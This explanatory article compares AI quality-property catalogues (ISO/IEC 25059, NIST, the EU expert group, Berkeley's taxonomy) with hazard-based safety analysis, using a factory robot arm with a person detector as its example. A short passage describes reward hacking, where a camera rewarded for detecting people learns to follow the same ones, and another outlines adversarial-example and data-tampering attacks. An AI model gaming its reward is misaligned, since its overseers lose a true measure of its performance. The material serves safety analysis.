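# Quality-property catalogues in AI risk analysis, and whether they are complete

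## What is a quality-property catalogue, and how does it differ from a list of hazards?

A quality-property catalogue is a fixed list of characteristics that an AI system ought to have to some degree, such as robustness, transparency, controllability and fairness. Standards bodies, regulators and auditors use these lists as the headings of an assessment. In a risk analysis, the analyst asks what could go wrong if the system is weak on each property. The lists come from software engineering, where people drew them up to specify and measure software quality. Safety engineers mostly start instead by listing the injuries and losses that might occur, then look for their causes.

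### One robot arm, two analyses

A factory cell might have a robot arm that lifts boxes from a conveyor onto pallets. A camera hangs above the cell, and a machine-learning detector searches each image for people. When the detector finds someone within two metres of the arm, the arm stops.

An analyst who starts from harm writes down "the arm crushes a worker's hand" and asks how that could happen. The arm would have to be moving while the hand was within reach. The detector might have missed the worker because she was kneeling behind a pallet. It might have found her in time, but the arm was swinging a heavy box at full speed and could not stop within two metres. Or a supervisor, tired of needless stops, might have switched the camera off. The analyst then considers other harms, including one caused by the stop itself, in which the arm halts so abruptly that the gripper drops the box on the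 person below.

A second analyst starts from properties. Under robustness, she asks what happens if the detector does worse in poor light, or on people who crouch or kneel. Under transparency, she asks whether the factory knows how much light the detector needs. If the supplier never passed that on, the factory may well mount the camera in a dim hall. Under controllability, she considers a worker outside the cell who sees an accident coming but has no stop button. Under auditability, she asks whether the system records near misses. If it doesn't, nobody learns that it overlooks kneeling people until one is hurt.

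The kneeling worker appears in both analyses, but neither analysis includes everything in the other. The catalogue leaves out the stopping distance and the falling box because its headings describe the AI component, and those hazards lie in the arm and the gripper. The analyst listing hazards could easily overlook the missing records, since a missing record injures nobody by itself.

### The terms

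The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish many of the standards in this field. Their guide *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, contains their basic safety vocabulary and is for people who draft safety clauses in other standards.

**Harm** there means injury to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The crushed hand is a harm, and so is a wrecked pallet of goods. Work on AI usually extends the term to other protected interests such as privacy, so a camera that secretly stores pictures of the staff harms them even if it injures nobody.

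A **hazard** is a potential source of harm. The moving arm is a hazard even when the hall is empty. In ISO/IEC terms, a worker stepping within its reach creates a hazardous situation, and a hazardous event occurs if the arm keeps swinging while she is there.

**Risk** combines the probability of a harm with its severity. In Guide 51, that probability depends on how exposed people are to the hazard, whether the hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm.

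A **risk factor** is anything about a system, its development or its setting that makes a hazard or a harm more likely or worse. ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on risk management for AI, uses the term "risk source". In the robot cell, risk factors include dim light, training images that show only standing adults, and a production bonus that tempts supervisors to switch the camera off.

A **quality property** is a characteristic that a system has to some degree and that people can specify and assess. The detector's robustness, for instance, is the degree to which it goes on finding people correctly as light, clothing and posture change. A weak property can act as a risk factor, but the risk also depends on where the system is used. Suppose, using invented figures, that the detector misses one person in a thousand, and half of those it misses fail to get out of the arm's way. If people enter the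 cell ten times a year, simple multiplication gives one injury in two hundred years. If they enter it twenty thousand times a year, the same detector, with the same robustness, gives ten injuries a year.

Finally, safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and what is tolerable depends on the context and the current values of society. ISO/IEC warn that the public tends to hear "safe" as protection from all hazards, when it can only mean protection from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm. They advise drafters to avoid the adjective where they can and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". A claim of safety therefore doesn't cover hazards that nobody thought of, and it is only about as reliable as the search for hazards that preceded it.

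**Safety assurance** is the work of using argument and evidence to justify confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the robot cell, the evidence might include measured stopping distances, tests of the detector in the hall's lighting, and a log of how often staff disabled the camera. The argument is the reasoning from all this evidence together to the conclusion that the cell is acceptably safe with these workers and these boxes.

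### From software quality to AI

The second analyst's headings originated outside safety, in software engineering, where a structured list of this kind is called a quality model. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019), which tries to fit such models to machine learning, lists the six characteristics in the first international one, ISO/IEC 9126 of 1991: functionality, reliability, usability, efficiency, maintainability and portability. *Industry Practitioners Perspectives on AI Model Quality* (2024) traces these models back to an earlier one by McCall and colleagues. ISO/IEC 9126 also included metrics. Its most lasting effect may have been on language. According to *Defining Quality Requirements for a Trustworthy AI Wildflower Monitoring Platform* (2023), many engineers may never actively use such standards, but the profession gained a common vocabulary for talking about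 quality.

ISO/IEC 25010 replaced the earlier standard in 2011, as part of the SQuaRE series (Systems and software Quality Requirements and Evaluation). Its product quality model had eight characteristics, and safety was not one of them. A companion model for quality in use, which covers how the product serves people in practice, did include "freedom from risk". Even so, arc42, a project that publishes templates and guidance for software architects, complained that safety was missing from the product characteristics. The 2023 edition has nine characteristics, and its foreword lists safety as new (ISO/IEC, 2023).

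By then work on extending the series to AI had begun. *Adapting SQuaRE for Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2019) argued that the series could not apply to machine learning as it stood, and cited a survey in which more than 40% of participants said that existing approaches to quality assurance did not work for such systems. The case for a new standard was partly convenience. *Quality Model for AI-based systems*, a proposal that the British standards body BSI published for comment, complained that anyone who wanted to evaluate an AI system as a whole had to read many scholarly articles just to find out which properties mattered.

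ISO/IEC 25059, published in 2023, extends the 2011 product quality model to AI. According to Natale (2022), in *Extensions of ISO/IEC 25000 Quality Models to the Context of Artificial Intelligence*, the committee kept the model's eight characteristics and added sub-characteristics to four of them, such as robustness under reliability and transparency under usability. Like the 2011 model, the new standard therefore had no safety characteristic. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (2024), which presents a method for makers of safety-critical products, notes this omission and adds both safety and data quality. The omission was partly a division of labour, since Natale mentions that the same committee was defining safety and explainability in separate documents. The draft second edition, on which national bodies voted until March 2026, follows the newer ISO/IEC 25010 and so includes safety as a characteristic.

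### Measuring quality and finding hazards

Committees made these models to help people specify and evaluate quality. In the scope of the new draft, ISO/IEC (2025) name two uses: consistent terminology for specifying, measuring and evaluating quality, and a set of characteristics against which people can check their stated requirements for completeness. ISO is also preparing a new edition of a companion document, ISO/IEC 25058, with measures for each heading. Austria's standards body, Austrian Standards, lists setting design objectives, testing objectives and acceptance criteria among the uses of such a model.

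In that scope, "completeness" describes the requirements, which are checked against the list. A buyer who has written requirements for the detector's accuracy and speed can compare them with the list and notice that she forgot robustness. This comparison doesn't test whether the list itself is complete, and the list's original purpose doesn't require such a test. The missing test becomes a problem when somebody uses the same list to find out what could hurt people, because anything missing from the list will also be missing from the analysis.

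The committee evidently thought it needed to explain how the two approaches relate. The European printing of the first edition (ISO/IEC, 2024) has an annex on "How a risk-based approach relates to a quality-based approach and quality models", and the draft of the second edition also includes it. In the 2022 draft (ISO/IEC, 2022), the annex has a general part, a part on the relationship with standards and a comparison of the approaches. The annex is informative, which means it imposes no requirements.

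How far apart the approaches lie is easiest to see from their working steps. On the **risk-based approach**, ISO/IEC tell the analyst in Guide 51 to:

1. identify the likely users and anyone else whom the product affects, including vulnerable people;
2. identify the intended use and the misuse that one can reasonably foresee;
3. identify each hazard at every stage, from installation through operation, maintenance and repair to disposal;
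4. estimate and evaluate the risk from each hazard;
5. reduce any risk that is not tolerable until it is.

For the robot cell, the first three steps consider the night cleaner, the packer who reaches in to free a jammed box because a restart takes ten minutes, and the technician who works beside the arm with the camera off. These people would not appear in a list of the AI system's properties, which are considered only in the last step, as one of several ways to reduce a risk.

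In the **quality-based approach**, the engineer chooses the characteristics that matter, sets a measure and a threshold for each, and tests the system against them. For example, a detector might be required to find at least 999 of every 1,000 people in a fixed set of test images. The detector passes or fails, and the result applies to any factory that buys the camera.

The approaches also treat errors differently. The 2022 draft notes that AI systems do not usually provide full correctness, because a certain error rate is expected. An engineer working to a quality requirement needs to know whether that rate is low enough, while a safety analyst cares most about which people make up the one in a thousand the system misses. The rate may be tolerable if the misses are random, but if the system misses the people who kneel to clear jams, it fails when the arm is closest to them, and the overall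 score does not show this.

A list of hazards and a catalogue of AI properties can also lead to different remedies. Guide 51 has a fixed order of priority: inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. Someone who follows that order may conclude that the arm should move too slowly to injure anyone, or that the cell needs a fence, and that protection should not depend on the camera at all. A catalogue of AI properties assumes that the AI system will be used, so it can show that the camera needs to be better, but it has no heading for whether there should be a camera.

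A quality-property catalogue that includes safety is still not a list of hazards. According to arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a product is safe to the degree that, in a stated setting, it does no harm to people, businesses, software, property or the environment. To rate the robot cell's safety, somebody must already know which harms are possible there and how they come about. The safety entry is a useful reminder to do a hazard analysis, but the assessor still has to do it.

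Despite these drawbacks, the property approach is not inferior, because it doesn't depend on anyone foreseeing a particular accident. A robustness requirement covers conditions that no analyst listed, such as a strange reflection or a new uniform, whereas a list of hazards protects only against its own entries. Properties also give buyers and auditors a way to compare products, and work on them can begin before anyone knows where a system will be used. ISO/IEC Guide 51 takes a middle position. It says that drafters should distinguish the roles of quality and safety, but may need quality requirements to ensure that a product consistently meets its safety requirements. On that view, once someone has identified what people need protection from, quality properties help keep that protection working.

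Many AI assessments nonetheless start with the properties and expect the risks to follow from them. Whether that is sound depends partly on which properties they use. *Challenges and Contributions in Quality of AI-Based Software* (2026), a survey of the research literature, collects complaints that the additions in ISO/IEC 25059 are too few, that its quality model is high-level and incomplete, and that the model's key characteristics still lack specific test methods. It also depends on whether any list of properties, however well chosen, can be enough to support a claim that a system is safe.

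## Which properties do the main catalogues list?

People who analyse AI risk by properties mostly draw on a few lists. The main ones are ISO/IEC 25059, the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the seven requirements of a European Union expert group, and a taxonomy of 150 properties from the University of California, Berkeley. The lists share many terms, but a term does not always have the same meaning in each list.

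### ISO/IEC 25059 and its second edition

The 2023 edition has five product entries that are new for AI, and the draft second edition keeps them all. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), the European printing of that draft, defines them roughly as follows:

- **Functional adaptability** (under functional suitability): how accurately a system can acquire information from data, or from the results of its earlier actions, and use it in later predictions.
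- **User controllability** (under usability): the degree to which a user can intervene appropriately, and in time, in the system's functioning.
- **Transparency** (also under usability): the degree to which appropriate information about the system reaches the relevant stakeholders.
- **Robustness** (under reliability): the degree to which the system can maintain its level of correctness "under any circumstances".
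- **Intervenability** (under security): the degree to which an operator can intervene in time to prevent a harm or a hazard.

In the robot cell, user controllability would cover the packer who wants the arm to pause while she clears a jam, and intervenability would cover the supervisor who has to stop the arm before it hits her. It isn't obvious why user controllability belongs with usability and intervenability with security.

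More of a property is not always better. The committee warns that functional adaptability can't be rated on a simple scale from bad to good, because a highly adaptive system may build on its own earlier mistakes. A detector that keeps learning from the factory's images might adapt to a new uniform, but after months in which nobody knelt, it might also learn to classify a worker kneeling beside a pallet as a box.

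The model for quality in use also gained two entries, transparency and the mitigation of societal and ethical risks. ISO/IEC TS 25058 (ISO/IEC, 2024), the guidance on evaluating all these entries, contains no exact measurements or thresholds, since these vary with the system. For some entries, such as interoperability, the guidance is a single sentence that refers the reader to the measures for ordinary software.

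The draft second edition has nine product headings and 46 sub-characteristics, up from eight and 36 in 2023. Five of the ten extra sub-characteristics are under the new safety heading: operational constraint, risk identification, fail safe, hazard warning and safe integration. The foreword lists four main changes, two of which align the text with the 2023 revisions of the general models for product quality and quality in use. Another adds a model for AI services, based on an existing model for services in general. Only environmental sustainability, a new entry under performance efficiency, doesn't come from a parent standard.

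The service model is for organisations that need both AI systems and support with them. Its new entries are traceability, service adaptability and customizability. In the draft, traceability means the degree to which people can trace the service's outcomes to or from the users' needs. An auditor will probably expect it to mean tracing a decision back to the data and the model version behind it.

In June 2026, three months after the vote on the draft closed, ISO's project list still showed it at that stage. In early September, arc42 listed it as a final draft that will replace the 2023 edition. There was no sign of publication by then, and CEN gives 18 July 2027 as the publication date for the European version.

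### NIST, the EU expert group and Berkeley

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, in January 2023. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the chapter on properties, a trustworthy system is:

- valid and reliable;
- safe;
- secure and resilient;
- accountable and transparent;
- explainable and interpretable;
- privacy-enhanced;
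- fair, with harmful bias managed.

NIST treats one of its seven characteristics, "valid and reliable", as a necessary condition of trustworthiness and draws it as the base under the others. It draws "accountable and transparent" as a vertical box beside the rest because that characteristic relates to all of them. How to balance the characteristics depends on the system and its use.

NIST is revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. According to *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a guide for risk managers, the framework's four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) will stay, but NIST had not published version 1.1 by March 2026. In July 2026 its website still described the revision as in progress. Of the seven characteristics, fairness seems the most likely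 to change, because NIST explains it partly in terms of equality and equity. NIST also continues to build on the framework, and in April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure.

*Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), from the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, lists seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. Each requirement has named parts. Technical robustness and safety, for example, covers resistance to attack, a fallback plan, accuracy and reproducible results. The guidelines are not law, but the EU AI Act later addressed many of the same concerns.

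The *Taxonomy of Trustworthiness for Artificial Intelligence*, from Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC), is much longer. It arranges 150 properties under NIST's characteristics and divides them by stage of the AI life cycle. The stages matter because the heading "robust" alone doesn't indicate when to check for a problem. For example, the time to ask whether the robot cell's training images include kneeling people is during data collection.

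The table compares where each property appears. The NIST column also gives the top level of CLTC's taxonomy, whose 150 entries are finer.

| Property | ISO/IEC 25059, 2023 edition | Draft second edition | NIST | EU expert group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Only as a risk to mitigate in use | Product heading with five parts | Heading | Shares a heading with robustness |
| Robustness | Under reliability | Under reliability | Part of "valid and reliable" | Shares a heading with safety |
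| Human control | User controllability and intervenability, under separate headings | The same | No heading | Heading |
| Transparency | Under usability, and again in use | Under interaction capability (formerly usability), and again in use | Shares a heading with accountability | Heading |
| Explainability | No entry | In a note | Heading, with interpretability | Under transparency |
| Accountability | Under security | Under security, and in a note | Shares a heading with transparency | Heading |
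| Auditability | No entry | No entry | No heading | Under accountability |
| Fairness | No heading | In a note | Heading | Heading, with diversity and non-discrimination |
| Privacy | No heading; confidentiality is under security | In a note; confidentiality is under security | Heading | Heading, with data governance |
| Environment | As a risk to mitigate in use | Also under performance efficiency | No heading | Shares a heading with societal well-being |

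### Where the lists disagree

The largest disagreement is over whether safety is one property among others or the result of them. The draft second edition lists safety alongside reliability and security, as a property an assessor can rate separately. The 2023 edition includes it only in the model for quality in use, as the mitigation of health and safety risks, so it depends on the setting. Guide 51 fits the 2023 view better, because it defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, which depends on the arm, the fence, the camera and the people together. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a report on functional safety and AI, also treats properties as influences on safety.

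If a catalogue lists safety as a property, a camera's failure to detect a kneeling worker can appear under both robustness and safety, and an assessor who adds up scores will count it twice. If the catalogue treats safety as a result, the camera's supplier can finish a product assessment without asking anybody about injuries, since injuries happen in use and nobody has used the camera yet. The second problem seems worse, because a double count is at least visible.

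Fairness has its own heading in the NIST and EU lists but not in ISO/IEC 25059. In the draft, the word appears in a note to the entry on societal and ethical risk mitigation, alongside privacy, the rule of law and labour practices. The nearest thing to a fairness test is under functional correctness, where ISO/IEC advise developers to test a model on datasets with known cohorts to find "positive or negative bias creep". An engineer who looked only for a fairness heading would miss this advice, which would help her find out whether the detector overlooks short people more often than tall ones.

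Auditability is covered least. Only the expert group names it, as a part of accountability. ISO/IEC 25059 lists related properties, such as testability, analysability and non-repudiation (the ability to prove that an action took place), but they describe the product. Auditability also depends on the factory and the supplier, because an independent inspector of the robot cell needs them to let her in and hand over the near-miss records. This may be why a product model does not include it. ISO's project list has a separate standard on AI system logging, along with documents on human oversight, controllability, explainability and bias. A property missing from one standard can therefore be covered in another, but an assessor who uses only ISO/IEC 25059 may never consider it.

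Some of the disagreement is hidden because the catalogues define the same terms differently. For example, ISO/IEC TR 24028, an overview of trustworthiness in AI (ISO/IEC, 2020), defines accountability as the property that makes it possible to trace an entity's actions uniquely to that entity. A login record can satisfy this definition, but it doesn't provide the audits, reports of harm and redress for the people affected that the EU expert group also includes in accountability. The draft of ISO/IEC 25059 uses the word both as a part of security and in the note on societal and ethical risks, where the narrower definition makes little sense.

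The 2020 overview takes its definition of safety from Guide 51, but for the definition of "risk" it refers the reader to the general risk management standard ISO 31000, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. This changes the borrowed definition of safety, because such an effect can be positive, whereas Guide 51's definition works only if risk is about harm.

The documents also differ in how they relate quality to trust. The 2020 overview defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations verifiably, and its example characteristics include quality, reliability, privacy and safety. In ISO/IEC 25059, quality is the overall concept, and the 2023 edition lists trust as a small part of user satisfaction. The overview's list is explicitly open, and according to the overview, the relevant characteristics vary with context and sector.

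### Robustness "under any circumstances"

Robustness is in every list. The definition in the draft of ISO/IEC 25059 requires more than any real system can deliver, though an engineer might expect robustness to be among the easier properties to test. For example, a person detector finds nobody if someone hangs a jacket over its camera. In CEN's printing, the definition comes right after the committee's own caveat that AI systems are not usually fully correct.

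The natural defence is that robustness is a matter of degree. The definition begins with "degree to which", so "any circumstances" could be the far end of a scale that nobody expects a system to reach. This is a fair reading, but it still leaves the assessor without a way to place a system on the scale. Suppose, with invented figures, that she compares two detectors:

| Share of people found | Bright light | Dim light | Steam |
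|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 99.9% | 99.0% | 60% |
| Detector B | 99.5% | 99.4% | 20% |

A loses 0.9 percentage points between bright and dim light and B loses 0.1, so B is more robust in a dry hall. A is far better beside a steam cleaner, though still too poor to protect anyone. If she scores each detector by its worst case and counts every circumstance, including the jacket, both get zero, and so does every other camera. If she takes an average, the result depends on how much weight she gives to steam, which the definition doesn't specify.

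It also measures constancy, not quality. A detector that found 70% of people in every kind of light would count as fully robust across those conditions, yet it would be unsafe to work near that arm. The assessor therefore has to set a minimum level as well as a permitted fall. And because the draft defines robustness by correctness, a detector that always finds the worker but takes three seconds longer in dim light is still robust. The delay comes under a separate heading, "time behaviour", although the arm will hit the worker whether she is detected too late or not at all.

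To get a usable requirement, someone has to specify what safety engineers call the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which a system is designed to work properly. For the robot cell, these might be light above a certain level, no steam, people standing, crouching or kneeling, and certain kinds of clothing. Even a limited domain with five factors at ten levels each has 100,000 combinations. To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than one person in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 independent images with no misses. Doing this for every combination would take about 300 million images. In practice the tester samples, so the assessor must also judge which combinations matter most. A person kneeling in dim light behind a pallet should be near the top.

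The assessor then has to decide what should happen outside the domain. NIST asks a robust system to maintain its performance under "a variety of circumstances", which is more modest but just as vague about which ones. It adds that in an unexpected setting the system should behave in ways that minimise harm to people. For the robot cell, that would mean stopping the arm when the picture is too dark to judge. The draft of ISO/IEC 25059 puts that behaviour under "fail safe", a part of safety. A supplier and a buyer could therefore agree on a contract for a "robust" detector while only one of them expects the arm to stop in the dark.

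### How the authors made the lists

According to DIN (2026), the German standards body, the working group on trustworthiness in the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI is responsible for the ISO/IEC list. National bodies comment and vote on its drafts. According to ISO (2026), a draft goes forward when the committee has reached consensus, and it needs approval from at least 75% of the member bodies that vote. The final draft then goes through a confirmation vote on the same terms.

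A vote like this is good evidence that engineers and officials in many countries can accept the wording, which is most of what a shared vocabulary needs. It provides little evidence about accidents, because a heading can pass without having caught a past failure, and nobody has to show that the headings cover the hazards of any particular product. The procedure also doesn't guarantee careful text at every stage. In the draft sent out for the vote, the definition of "control" carries a note about social sustainability that belongs to the entry above it.

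NIST wrote its framework at the direction of Congress and collected outside comments on successive drafts. It published the comments on its website, so anyone can check whether a missing property was raised and left out. This kind of consultation catches omissions that bother people with time to comment, but some of those affected, such as night cleaners in robot cells, seldom do. Because NIST is a government agency, its list can also change when the government does, as is happening in the current revision.

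The EU expert group derived its seven requirements from four principles based on fundamental rights: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. More than 500 contributors commented on the draft before the final version came out in April 2019. Starting from these principles explains why fairness is a full heading in the EU list but only a word in a note in ISO/IEC 25059, which is based on a model of software quality. The derivation gives a reason for each requirement, but it doesn't show that the requirements are enough to meet the principles. Whether they are enough to prevent harm, in particular, depends on what the harms are.

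CLTC built its taxonomy by merging existing lists. Its paper compares several frameworks for trustworthy AI that informed the taxonomy, and an appendix links the properties to international standards. A merged list should have fewer gaps than any of its sources, because one source can cover what another misses, but merging can't reliably fill a gap that all the sources share. The total of 150 properties also depends partly on how finely they are divided. Splitting "secure" into ten properties would raise the total without covering any new hazards.

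The catalogues borrow from one another, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. ISO/IEC 25059 inherits most of its entries from the software model, CLTC uses NIST's headings, and NIST took its definition of robustness from an ISO/IEC document. If all of them include transparency, that doesn't count as several independent findings that transparency matters. For the same reason, a hazard missing from one list is more likely to be missing from the others.

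## How is a property turned into risk factors?

An engineer can't tell from a heading such as robustness what to change. The analyst first works out what could weaken the property in a particular system (the risk factors), then what would happen as a result (the hazards), and only then chooses a measure. In the robot cell, she might start from robustness, notice that the training images show only standing adults, conclude that the arm may keep moving beside a kneeling packer, and ask for new images or a fence. Several published guides help with this work, but they differ on what counts as a property and what counts as a risk factor.

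### Goals and causes in ISO/IEC 23894

ISO/IEC 23894 has two lists. Annex A contains objectives, which an organisation wants to achieve or protect, and Annex B contains risk sources, which endanger them. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, a summary by the American National Standards Institute, names the entries:

- **Objectives:** safety, security, privacy, fairness, robustness, maintainability, accountability, transparency and explainability, care for the environment, enough expertise in AI, and good data for training and testing.
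- **Risk sources:** complexity of the environment, lack of transparency and explainability, level of automation, sources related to machine learning, hardware issues, life cycle issues, and technology readiness.

*Risk Management and ISO/IEC 23894* (Deussen, 2022), a slide deck by one of the standard's editors, describes AI risks as "related to" objectives and "caused by" risk sources. The analyst first identifies what is of value to the organisation, to individuals and to society. She then looks for the sources, possible outcomes, controls and consequences. She estimates how likely and how serious the consequences are, compares the result with criteria the organisation set beforehand, and decides what to do.

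According to Deussen, the standard is guidance only and can't serve as a basis for certification. It concerns risks to the organisation and treats effects on other people as part of those risks. This matters when the analyst chooses a remedy, because one option is to share the risk, for instance by buying insurance. Insurance reduces the factory's loss after an accident, but it doesn't make the packer's hand any less likely to end up under the arm.

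Transparency and explainability appear in both lists, as goals and, when lacking, as causes. Transparency is a goal because the people in the hall have an interest in knowing that a camera is watching them and what it stores. If the factory keeps this from them, it has failed them even if nobody gets hurt. A lack of transparency is a cause in the example of the dim hall, where the missing information about light leads to a missed worker.

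The assessor asks a different question about each entry, and the remedies can differ. For the goal, she asks whether people received the information they should have. For the cause, she asks how much the missing information raises the probability of an injury. She might then fit a light meter that stops the arm whenever the hall gets too dark. This would remove much of the danger, but people would still lack the information, so the goal would remain unmet. An assessor who has only one line for transparency may cross it off once the meter is fitted, or count one gap as two separate risks.

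Other objectives could also be listed as both goals and causes. For example, a lack of security or robustness can cause an injury, but the committee listed security and robustness only as goals. Whether something is a goal or a cause depends on its place in a chain of events, so the analyst has to decide for each chain.

### Six factors or eight

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical printing of ISO/IEC TR 5469. It deals with functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a device doing its job correctly, as when the detector has to stop the arm. Clause 8 reviews the literature on six "properties and related risk factors":

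- the level of automation and control;
- the degree of transparency and explainability;
- the complexity of the environment, with vague specifications;
- resilience to malicious inputs;
- hardware;
- the maturity of the technology.

Several of these aren't quality properties in the sense of ISO/IEC 25059. Nobody wants a complex environment for its own sake, and a high level of automation, meaning that the system works largely without human supervision, is neither good nor bad in itself. The entries are more like scales on which the analyst places the system and its setting, and a risk factor is an unfavourable position on a scale.

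To make this testable, ISO/IEC divide an AI system into three stages: acquiring data, learning from it, and producing outputs. For each stage, the developer names desirable properties, breaks them down into topics, chooses methods for each topic, and derives acceptance criteria from the methods. In the robot cell, a desirable property of the data would be that the images represent the people who work there. One topic would be posture, the method might be to count and test images for each posture, and the criterion might be no misses in 3,000 test images of kneeling people. The developer still has to argue that meeting all the criteria reduces the risk to a tolerable level.

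Steimers and Schneider (2022), of the German accident insurers' institute for occupational safety, list eight sources of risk in *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*, divided into two groups. The ethical group contains fairness, privacy, and the degree of automation and control. The other group, which they link to reliability and robustness and so directly to safety, contains the complexity of the task and environment, transparency and explainability, security, hardware, and technological maturity. They leave safety off the list because they regard it as the result of a reliable and robust system. They drew the sources from research on machine learning, compared them with draft regulations and standards, and added hardware after checking the list against fatal accidents.

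The division doesn't suit the robot cell well. Whether the packer can stop the arm comes under automation and control, which is in the ethical block, so a safety engineer who worked only through the other block could overlook the stop button. Steimers and Schneider accept that the allocation is debatable, and mention that fairness measures can also make a system more robust. Six of their eight sources match clause 8, but the two documents share examples and much of their wording, so they aren't independent.

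### Complex environments and vague specifications

People mostly use machine learning for tasks that nobody can write down as rules, such as recognising a person from above, so nobody can write a complete specification of these tasks either. With ordinary software, a tester can check each statement in the specification. With a learned detector, the training images replace the specification, and they contain no statement that a kneeling packer counts as a person. According to ISO/IEC TR 5469, the system cannot learn what is not in the data, and it will probably learn what is in the data, but not always perfectly.

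A vague specification also makes it harder to define the safety function. "Stop when a person is within two metres" leaves open whether a hand reaching through a gap in the pallets, or someone sitting in a forklift, counts as a person. Until the factory decides, a tolerable failure rate has no clear meaning, because nobody knows what counts as a failure.

One remedy is to replace the requirement with a simpler one. Steimers and Schneider give the example of a robot arm that must not reach for a human, which is hard to learn because humans vary so much. Requiring the arm to grip only certain workpieces makes the task much easier, because the developer can describe those completely. This is a good idea for the gripper, but it doesn't stop the arm from hitting someone on its way to a permitted workpiece, so the robot cell would still need a way to detect people or keep them out.

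Systems that learn by trial and error have two further problems. The first is reward hacking, in which the system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Both documents describe a movable camera that is rewarded for detecting people and learns to follow the same people around, so it misses events elsewhere. The second is safe exploration, since a system may try something dangerous while learning. An arm should therefore do such learning in a simulation, or under a separate control that can overrule it.

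In a later clause, ISO/IEC use the hazard analysis to make the data requirements less vague. They want the developer to check four things:

1. whether the data include every safety-relevant scenario from the hazard analysis;
2. whether the test data cover all reasonable variations of the situations that cause each risk;
3. whether there are enough data, and diverse enough, for each of those situations;
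4. whether the results stay stable when an input changes in ways that shouldn't matter.

For the robot cell, one scenario is a packer kneeling to clear a jam, and its variations include which way she faces and how much of her the pallet hides. This works in the opposite direction from a property catalogue. The developer starts with the list of possible accidents and uses it to work out which images a robust detector needs, instead of guessing.

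### Data drift and concept drift

A detector can also get worse after the supplier has finished testing it, because the factory changes. In **data drift**, the inputs no longer resemble the training data. Seasons can cause this, since a hall with skylights is darker in winter, and so can maintenance. Both documents mention a replacement sensor with a different bias voltage, which is a constant offset in its signal. If a technician fits such a camera above the cell, every picture may come out slightly darker. The technician might not notice, but the training data contained no pictures like these.

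In **concept drift**, the relationship between the input and the right answer changes, though the pictures may look the same as before. Suppose, with invented figures, that a worker walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second, and that the detector and the arm together need one second to bring the arm to a halt. She covers 1.6 metres in that time, so the two-metre limit leaves 40 centimetres to spare. If the factory then speeds up the arm and stopping takes 1.5 seconds, she covers 2.4 metres and reaches the arm while it is still moving. The two-metre limit is now too short, even though the detector finds as many people as before and a test of its robustness would show no change.

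Data drift is easier to notice than concept drift, because software can compare today's pictures with the training pictures without knowing who was in them. To notice concept drift, somebody has to compare the system's decisions with what should have happened, or remember that the two-metre limit depends on the arm's speed.

The usual response is to retrain the model, either on a selection of the data or with more weight on some examples. But according to ISO/IEC TR 5469, nobody can separate the effects of different training data inside the finished model, so data added to reduce one risk may weaken the protection against another. For example, pictures from the new camera could make the detector worse at finding kneeling people. The factory should therefore repeat all the hazard tests after an update. It also needs a safe moment to install the update and a way to detect a failed installation.

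### Manipulated inputs

Some inputs, such as a message too long for the memory reserved for it, break the software itself. Existing IT security standards deal with these. Other inputs leave the software running normally but make the model compute the wrong result. According to ISO/IEC TR 5469, following the existing standards isn't enough for these inputs.

The best-known inputs of this kind are adversarial examples. An attacker uses optimisation to find a tiny change to a picture, often too small for a person to see, that makes the model classify it differently. The attacker may not need access to the factory's own detector, since an adversarial example that fools one model often fools others, and many developers start from the same public models. Keeping the camera off the network doesn't help much either, because an attacker can alter the objects it photographs. Steimers and Schneider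 describe an experiment in which researchers put stickers on traffic signs and the model misread them at a high rate. An attacker can also tamper with the training data, so that the model learns the mistake.

Developers can train the model on adversarial examples, try to clean the pictures before they reach the model, or resize and compress them at random. Both documents report that two of the cleaning methods fail in some scenarios, that random changes aren't always sufficient, and that combining several models doesn't always help.

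How much protection a system needs depends on who might attack it. ISO/IEC suggest that a developer may sometimes omit protection if the only possible victims are also the possible attackers. This would be a poor argument for leaving the robot cell unprotected against a worker who wears a patch that hides him from the detector, even if he endangers only himself. He wears the patch to reduce stops and doesn't intend to get hurt, and Guide 51 tells analysts to include reasonably foreseeable misuse. The supervisor with the production bonus could also hand out patches to everyone else.

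### Hardware and maturity

A hardware fault has more chances to affect the result in a detector of this kind than in ordinary software, because the detector moves far more data and does far more arithmetic. Steimers and Schneider distinguish random failures, such as radiation changing a value in memory, from systematic ones, such as errors made when engineers transfer a model from the Python code used in training to the C code on a small controller. A common cause, such as heat, can also make several components fail at once. If the detector runs in a remote data centre, the network can delay or lose the message that should stop the arm.

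Some research suggests that neural networks absorb some of the errors caused by hardware faults because their calculations are partly redundant. It is hard to predict how much they absorb, so a safety case can't easily rely on it. ISO/IEC give hardware only one paragraph, in clause 8. They say that reliable hardware is as important for AI as for other systems, and refer readers to existing standards for the types of fault.

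Technological maturity is how well people have tested a technology in a particular kind of use and how free of errors it has become. A new technology makes the analyst's other estimates less reliable because there are few past failures to learn from, though its newness does not itself cause injury. Steimers and Schneider suggest looking at hours of operation in a similar setting and the incidents reported during that time.

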